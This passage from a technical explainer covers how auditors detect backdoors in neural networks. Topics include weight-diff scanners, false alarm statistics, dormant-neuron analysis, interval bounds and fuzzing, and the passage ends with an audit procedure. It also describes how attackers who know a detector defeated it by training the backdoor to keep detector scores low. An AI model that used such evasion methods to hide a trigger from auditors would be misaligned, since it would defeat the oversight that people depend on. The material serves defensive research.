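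The false alarm rate is uncertain too, because it comes from 3 mistakes on 31 checkpoints. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 26%. If 1 checkpoint in 1,000 were altered, only about 0.4% to 4% of alarms would then be real. For half of them to be real, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%. Establishing a rate that low would take a test on over 3,000 unaltered checkpoints, even if the detector made no mistakes.

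Astra raised one false alarm among 103 unaltered checkpoints. The same calculation puts the share of its alarms that are real at about 7%, but the data are compatible with anything from about 1% to 75%, an even wider range.

All of this assumes that the detector would catch the same share of altered checkpoints elsewhere, and the test was too narrow to establish that. It covered one family of alterations in three base models. Each combination of base model and trigger type had 19 versions, most differing only in a few settings. Zeng and colleagues split individual checkpoints between training and testing, so the classifier had almost certainly trained on close variants of the altered checkpoints in its test.

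The unaltered checkpoints also seem to come from a wider range of models than the altered ones, so some of the classifier's success could come from recognising the three base models. A test on altered versions of a fourth model would help rule this out. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their detector needs testing on other kinds of alteration.

### Attackers who know the detector

An attacker can also try to avoid a known detector. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, a security officer at Exabeam, argues that a scanner that catches changes made in experiments won't necessarily catch an attacker who designs around it. Zeng and colleagues did not report a test against such an attacker.

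Khilar tested a detector that subtracts the original model's weights from those of a suspect fine-tuned model, then scores every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the change in certain early layers acts on it. A high score means little by itself, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to give the same tokens high scores. The scores from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in several clean versions and picks the token that stands out most.

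On two small language models, the method's top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. For a backdoor triggered by "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model.

Two attackers who knew the method defeated it. The first hid the trigger in all 16 models tested, but this destroyed the backdoor in 4 of them. The second trained the backdoor to keep the detector's score low. The method then failed on all 8 models, while the backdoor still worked every time and clean accuracy stayed the same.

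Khilar's experiments also show that a trace of a backdoor in the weights may not identify the neurons responsible. The detector found the trigger, but when Khilar reset every weight it reads to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the response to the trigger did not depend on those weights. Khilar tested models with at most about half a billion parameters on an artificial task, so larger models may behave differently.

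This detector needs a trusted copy of the original weights, which would also help against the Microsoft alteration. Help Net Security quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, as saying that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its original weights and that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt.

Mathematical results support the second claim for some attackers. The 2022 proof that a trainer can hide a backdoor from an auditor who has the weights assumes that the auditor has limited computing power. Khilar cites a later proof, for a class of deep networks, that holds even if the auditor's computing power is unlimited. Both proofs concern an attacker who constructs the weights directly. For an attacker who can only poison the training data, Khilar cites an argument for the opposite conclusion, that an auditor with the weights can reconstruct any trigger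 that poisoning can install.

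## Can an audit ignore neurons that never activate?

An audit can ignore neurons that never activate on the tested inputs if it only has to explain what the model does on those inputs, but not if it has to rule out a backdoor, because a neuron that detects a trigger is also inactive on every input without one. For some inactive neurons, an auditor can prove that no permitted input activates them. The auditor can delete the rest, inspect their weights, or search for inputs that activate them.

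### Why it seems safe

A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on every input in the probe set adds nothing to the next layer on those inputs. Deleting it doesn't change any answer on the probe set, so an explanation of those answers can leave it out.

*Lossless Compression of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Kumar and Ramalingam, 2020) defines two networks f and g as locally equivalent with respect to a set of inputs D if f(x) = g(x) for every x in D. By this definition, a ReLU network and a copy without the neurons that stay silent on the probe set are locally equivalent with respect to that set.

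Researchers who explain or compress networks often call neurons that never activate dead and set them aside. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024), which describes what single neurons in image models respond to, counts a neuron as dead if its largest activation on the probing data is below 0.01, and calls such neurons "not meaningful to explain". Three of its six models had no dead neurons in the layer examined, and in the other three the share was 5%, 7% and 100%. In compression research, *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) calls a neuron dead if its output becomes zero on the entire training set and stays zero.

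Ignoring neurons that never activate can save an audit a lot of work. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, ran over 20 million tokens of varied text and code through OPT, a family of language models that use the ReLU activation function. In some layers of the largest model, which has 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of the neurons never activated. These dead neurons were in the first half of the network.

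### Where the argument stops

The argument holds only for inputs in the probe set. In the three-neuron network, h2 detects the trigger and h3 is harmless. Both are silent on clean inputs, so deleting them gives a network that is locally equivalent on those inputs. If D contains every input with coordinates between 0 and 1, deleting h3 still changes nothing, but deleting h2 changes the classification of (0.9, 1) from B to A.

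It is easy to mistake a neuron that is inactive on the tested inputs for one that never activates. For example, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* describes its dead neurons as ones that "don't activate on any inputs", although the test covered only the probing data.

Voita and colleagues point out that a neuron may be silent because nothing can activate it, or because it responds to a pattern too rare to appear in their data. In their largest model, 5,351 neurons each responded almost exclusively to a few tokens, such as variants of the word "weather". A similar neuron for a very rare word would have looked dead. They also found neurons that activate only at the first few positions of a text, which would look dead to an auditor who discards those positions.

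The language of the probe set matters too. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) identifies neurons that are consistently important for text in one language. An English probe set could miss neurons that a model needs for another language.

More varied data activates many inactive neurons, but not all. *Sharing Matters* (2024) found that under 10% of non-activated neurons in a test of factual knowledge stayed inactive across all the examples. Dead neurons, which never activate on a whole dataset, are much more likely to stay inactive on other data. In *Aurora* (2026), 99.7% of the dead neurons found in a language model called Rnj-1 were dead on every dataset tested, which included code, mathematics and ordinary text. A neuron that detects a secret trigger would also be dead on all of those datasets, so this result doesn't prove that the model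 never uses these neurons.

A list of silent neurons can also go out of date. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) reports that further training can turn on a neuron that was silent on a batch of data. The neuron's own weights need not change, because changes in earlier parts of the model can alter its inputs.

### What a silent sample shows

Suppose a neuron activates on a share p of the inputs from some source. The chance that it stays silent on n independent inputs from that source is

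(1 − p)^n

If a neuron activates on a fraction p of the inputs from some source, the probability that it stays dormant on n independent inputs from that source is (1 − p)^n. Setting this probability to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n for large n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. An auditor who sees no activation in n inputs can therefore say with 95% confidence that the neuron activates on at most about 3/n of the inputs from that source. For n = 10,000, the limit is about 0.03%.

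This calculation is for one neuron chosen in advance. An auditor usually checks thousands of neurons and then picks out the silent ones, which makes it more likely that at least one was silent only by chance. ResNet-18 has about 4,800 neurons. For the limit to hold for all of its silent neurons at once, with 95% confidence, it must rise to ln(4,800 / 0.05) / n, or about 0.11%.

The inputs also have to be independent. With 20 million tokens, 3/n is 0.000015%, but tokens from the same document tend to share a subject and a style, so the number of separate documents is a more realistic value for n.

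A neuron that rarely activates can still matter once many people use a model. A neuron that activates on 1 input in 100,000 would probably not activate on any of 10,000 probe inputs, but would activate about ten times in a million inputs. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes this situation for rare failures. If a fraction ε of inputs is of the rare kind, an evaluation with m samples will probably contain none when mε is far below 1, but a deployment with N inputs will probably contain some once Nε is at least 1.

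In that formula, ε is the same in evaluation and deployment, so a larger evaluation would eventually find the rare inputs. A backdoor is worse for the auditor because the attacker decides how often the trigger appears. If the attacker puts the trigger in a share q of deployment inputs, the trigger neuron activates on about that share. The probe set contains no triggers, so it gives no information about q. Increasing it from 10,000 to 10 million clean inputs would make the upper limit on how often the neuron activates on clean inputs 1,000 times tighter, but q would still be unknown.

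Methods for forecasting rare behaviour don't remove this problem. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from an evaluation to deployments up to 1,000 times larger, but it assumes that both receive the same kinds of queries. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies outputs too rare to sample, using small transformers and a formally specified distribution of inputs. Searching for inputs that cause the rare output worked better than extrapolating from the model's usual behaviour, and both worked better than plain sampling. An auditor looking for a trigger has no such distribution, but the result is still a reason to search for unusual inputs instead of collecting more ordinary ones.

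There are also theoretical limits on what examples can prove. In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) study the smallest set of labelled examples that proves a model computes the right function. For some simple networks, adding a single unnecessary neuron-like unit makes that set grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For example, if a unit could activate on just one combination of 30 binary inputs, ruling it out by testing alone would take about a billion tests. In their experiments, models trained to recognise correct binary additions passed extensive checks but still made errors that were hard to find by random sampling.

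### Can any permitted input activate the neuron?

An auditor can sometimes answer this from the weights without running any inputs. If every input lies between 0 and 1, a first-layer neuron receives its largest possible value when the inputs with positive weights are 1 and the rest are 0. That value is

U = b + Σ_i max(w_i, 0)

where b is the bias and w_i are the input weights. If U is zero or less, a ReLU neuron is silent on every permitted input.

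For h2, which has weights 0 and 2 and a bias of −1, U is 1. For h3, which has weights 1 and −1 and a bias of −1.5, U is −0.5. So no input can activate h3, and an auditor can safely ignore it. But h2 can activate, and the calculation also gives an input that activates it, x2 = 1, which is the trigger.

The result depends on which inputs the auditor counts as permitted. In *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability*, Serra, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tried narrowing that set for handwritten digits to images whose 784 pixel values sum to between 15 and 320, the range they had seen in real digits. This cut the average computing time by about 18%. The restriction is sensible for compression but unsuitable for a security audit, because an attacker can send images that look nothing like a digit.

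For the first layer the limit is exact. In deeper layers it becomes loose because a neuron's inputs are the outputs of other neurons, which can't all take their extreme values at once. The standard quick method, interval bound propagation, ignores this. It gives each neuron a lowest value l and a highest value u, then calculates the next layer's upper limit as

U = b + Σ_i max(w_i, 0) · u_i + Σ_i min(w_i, 0) · l_i

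*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) gives a simple example of how interval arithmetic can overestimate a range. If x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic puts it between −1 and 1.

The same thing can happen in the small network. Suppose it has a fourth neuron h4 = ReLU(x1), a copy of h1, and a second-layer neuron ReLU(h1 − h4 − 0.5). The two copies always cancel, so the second-layer neuron receives −0.5 and never activates. Interval arithmetic treats h1 and h4 as independent, so it allows h1 to be 1 while h4 is 0 and gives an upper limit of 0.5. An auditor relying on that limit would have to treat the dead neuron as possibly reachable.

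These errors build up because each layer's loose limits become the next layer's inputs. According to *Scaling Mixed-Integer Programming for Certification of Neural Network Controllers Using Bounds Tightening* (2024), the limits loosen exponentially with depth. Tracking how each neuron depends on the original inputs can tighten them. In a small example from *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020), this narrowed the computed output range from [−5, 7] to [−1, 3].

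An auditor using interval arithmetic may mistake a dead neuron for a reachable one, but never the reverse. Loose limits therefore add neurons to examine without hiding any trigger neurons.

For small networks, Serra and colleagues' 2020 method can determine exactly whether any permitted input activates a given neuron. It gives each earlier ReLU a yes-or-no variable for whether it is on, requires all the outputs to be consistent with one permitted input, and finds the largest value the neuron can receive. The time this takes can grow exponentially with network size.

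The 2021 method by Serra and colleagues analyses all the neurons together. Proving that a neuron is dead requires showing that no permitted input activates it, but a single input that activates it proves that it is reachable. The method therefore searches for an input that activates as many of the neurons not yet activated as possible, removes those neurons from the list and repeats. When no permitted input can activate any of the remaining neurons, they are provably dead. On CIFAR-10 it was typically 183 times faster than the earlier method. It could analyse networks with five layers of 100 neurons or two layers of 800 within minutes, but the researchers say it doesn't apply to very large networks.

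This method was built for compression, but an auditor could use it to generate tests. The auditor can run each input that activates a previously silent neuron through the full network and check whether the answer changes suspiciously.

However, the test may not clear many neurons. In their 2020 experiments, Serra and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 25, 50 or 100 neurons on handwritten digits. With ordinary training, no neuron in any of the 93 networks was dead for every permitted image. When they added a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, the networks with 100 neurons per layer had on average about 19 dead neurons in one layer and 11 in the other. Whether the test shortens the auditor's list therefore depends heavily on how the network was trained.

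Language models are harder still. In the gated layers described earlier, the weighted sum that controls a neuron's gate has no bias, so any neuron with non-zero gate weights has some input that makes the sum positive. A test that allows every list of numbers of the right length as input would therefore count every such neuron as reachable. A useful test would have to account for which lists the earlier layers can produce from actual text.

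### Ignore, delete, inspect or activate

An auditor has four main options for a silent neuron that some input might activate. The table shows how each works on a neuron that only detects a trigger, one that helps with rare legitimate inputs, and one that serves both the ordinary task and a backdoor.

| Option | Trigger neuron | Rare but useful neuron | Shared neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | backdoor stays | ability stays | backdoor stays |
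| Delete | backdoor removed | ability lost | not silent, so backdoor stays |
| Inspect the weights | may look unusual | may look unusual too | may differ from an original copy |
| Activate on purpose | shows the effect, and perhaps the trigger | shows the effect | may reveal the trigger, if the auditor tests active neurons too |

An auditor who ignores a neuron assumes that it outputs zero on every input the model will ever receive, and deleting the neuron makes that assumption true. An explanation of the network that leaves out h2 is wrong for triggered inputs, but it becomes right for all inputs if the auditor also deletes h2. Deleting a neuron is therefore better than ignoring it when security matters more than keeping rare abilities.

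Deleting neurons that look dead can remove more of a model's rare abilities than the audit shows. Suppose a network has 1,000 neurons that each help with a different 0.01% of inputs. Each has about a 37% chance of staying silent on 10,000 probe inputs, so about 370 of them will look dead. Deleting those 370 would affect about 3.7% of the model's inputs but leave accuracy on the probe set unchanged, since the neurons did nothing there. The auditor therefore has to check the damage on fresh inputs.

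In their 2021 compression experiments, Serra and colleagues listed the neurons that were always off or always on across the whole training set, which has 50,000 or 60,000 images depending on the dataset. These made up 32% to 42% of the neurons on average. Between 0.6% and 1.2% of the listed neurons changed state on the test images. The test images came from the same source as the training images, so inputs from a new source would probably change the state of more neurons.

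Deleting dormant neurons doesn't remove a backdoor in neurons that clean inputs activate. If the network uses a smooth activation function such as SiLU, deleting thousands of nearly silent neurons can also slightly change its answers on clean inputs.

Inspecting the weights keeps rare abilities intact, but it requires judgement. Voita and colleagues compare a neuron's outgoing weights with a language model's vocabulary to see which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. This doesn't require the neuron to activate, so an auditor could use it on silent ones. In over 80% of the neurons that detect particular tokens, the outgoing weights made those same tokens less likely, so the weights may hint at the trigger. The researchers measured this only in neurons that had activated on their data.

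Weight size is a less reliable guide. In Serra and colleagues' 2021 networks, some weights of provably dead neurons were so large that removing the smallest weights first would leave them in place until about 99% of all weights were gone. An auditor looking for large weights would flag these neurons, even though no permitted input can activate them.

An auditor can overwrite a neuron's output, as in the brain-stimulation test described earlier, or search for an input that activates the neuron. Overwriting shows what would happen if the neuron activated, but not whether any input could activate it, which is why that test flagged the harmless h3 as well as h2.

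### Fuzzing for rarely used paths

Finding an input that activates a silent neuron is like finding one that triggers a bug in a rarely used branch of a program. Software testers often look for such bugs by fuzzing, which means running the program on many varied inputs.

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CatchBackdoor*, applied the idea to backdoored image classifiers. They define a neuron's contribution as the gradient of the network's error with respect to the neuron's activation. A neural path consists of the neurons with the largest contributions in each layer and the connections between them. The method has four steps:

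1. Run a clean image or random noise through the network and record its path.
2. Repeatedly adjust the path to increase the contributions of its neurons, until the neurons in it stop changing.
3. Work backwards from this path to a pattern of pixels that would produce it, and add the pattern to the starting image.
4. Do this for many starting images. If more than half of the resulting images go to the same class, report a backdoor that targets that class.

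Ranking neurons by contribution has an advantage over ranking them by activation, because a silent neuron can have a large contribution. On the clean input (0.9, 0), h2 outputs zero. With the two-class loss used earlier, its contribution is still 1.68, the highest of the three neurons. Raising h2 would quickly increase the error.

Finding the pixels that activate a silent neuron is harder. The ReLU is flat below zero, so at x2 = 0 a small change in x2 doesn't change h2, and a gradient-based search has no direction to follow. Starting from random noise could help. If x2 is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, it is above 0.5 half the time, which is enough to activate h2.

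Jin and colleagues tested CatchBackdoor with 11 attacks on seven networks and detected every backdoor. ABS, the brain-stimulation method, missed one attack on all seven networks. That attack trains the network to hide the difference between clean and triggered images. CatchBackdoor got a clear signal from the attack with three neurons per layer in each path but not with one, which suggests that several neurons produced the backdoor together.

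On CIFAR-10, where images are 32 pixels wide, CatchBackdoor still found the backdoor when the trigger was 22 pixels wide and covered almost half the image. Neural Cleanse no longer found it once the trigger was 10 pixels wide. As the trigger grew, the share of images that the network assigned to the attacker's class fell from 94% to 70%. When CatchBackdoor started from random noise instead of clean images, the share was between 60% and 90%, depending on the network and the attack.

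Other results were closer to the 50% cutoff, including a share of 55% to 61% for an attack that changes the visual style of the whole image. Jin and colleagues also assume that the backdoor has one trigger and one target class. A backdoor that causes random wrong answers, like the traffic-sign one from 2017, might not send half of the images to any one class. They report that their method still detected two attacks designed to avoid it, but they designed both attacks themselves.

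More recent work on language models is less directly useful for silent neurons. *NeuronFuzz* (2026) uses the activity of selected neurons to guide a search for prompts that expose safety failures. It selects neurons whose activations help a classifier tell its training prompts apart. A neuron that is silent on all of those prompts can't help, so the method would never select it.

Testers could also aim for high neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. Full coverage would leave no silent neurons. However, it is unclear how closely coverage is related to errors in a transformer, and *Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) is a recent attempt to measure this. A test can also activate a trigger neuron too weakly to change the answer. In the small network, the input (0.9, 0.6) activates h2 strongly enough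 to lower the score from 1.6 to −0.4, which changes the answer from A to B. With x2 = 0.55, h2 still activates, but the score is 0.6 and the answer stays A.

### A procedure for auditors

These methods work best in order, with the cheap and conclusive checks before the expensive and uncertain ones:

1. **Compare the model with its original weights, if a trusted copy exists.** Zeng and colleagues advise this because ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights a little, while the alterations they studied change a few neurons a lot. An exact match means that nobody has altered the model since its release, so the remaining question is whether to trust the original developer.
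2. **Decide which inputs count as permitted.** Include everything an attacker could send, even if no ordinary user would send it.
3. **Record activations on a varied probe set.** Cover different subjects, languages and input lengths. Record each neuron's largest absolute activation as well as its average.
4. **List the silent neurons, with the number of independent inputs and their source.** The 3/n limit means little without both.
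5. **Try to prove that the listed neurons are unreachable.** The auditor can safely ignore any neuron that passes, for as long as the weights and the permitted inputs stay the same.
6. **Inspect the remaining neurons.** Start with those that would have a large effect on the answer if they activated.
7. **Force them to activate, and search for inputs that activate them naturally.** Start some searches from random inputs, because clean ones may give no gradient. Run any input that works through the whole network.
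8. **Delete the silent neurons that nobody can explain, if the model's users can accept losing some rare abilities.** Measure the damage on fresh inputs, separately for each class, language or task. If an important ability suffers, restore the neurons responsible and examine them more closely.
9. **Check the active neurons too.** None of the previous four steps covers a backdoor in neurons that clean inputs use, so the auditor also needs methods that don't start from silence.
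10. **Limit what the model can do.** Zeng and colleagues recommend keeping credentials and sensitive files out of an AI agent's reach, logging its actions, and requiring a person to approve important ones. These measures reduce the harm from a trigger that the audit missed.
11. **Repeat the audit after every update to the weights.** Further training can activate neurons that were silent before.
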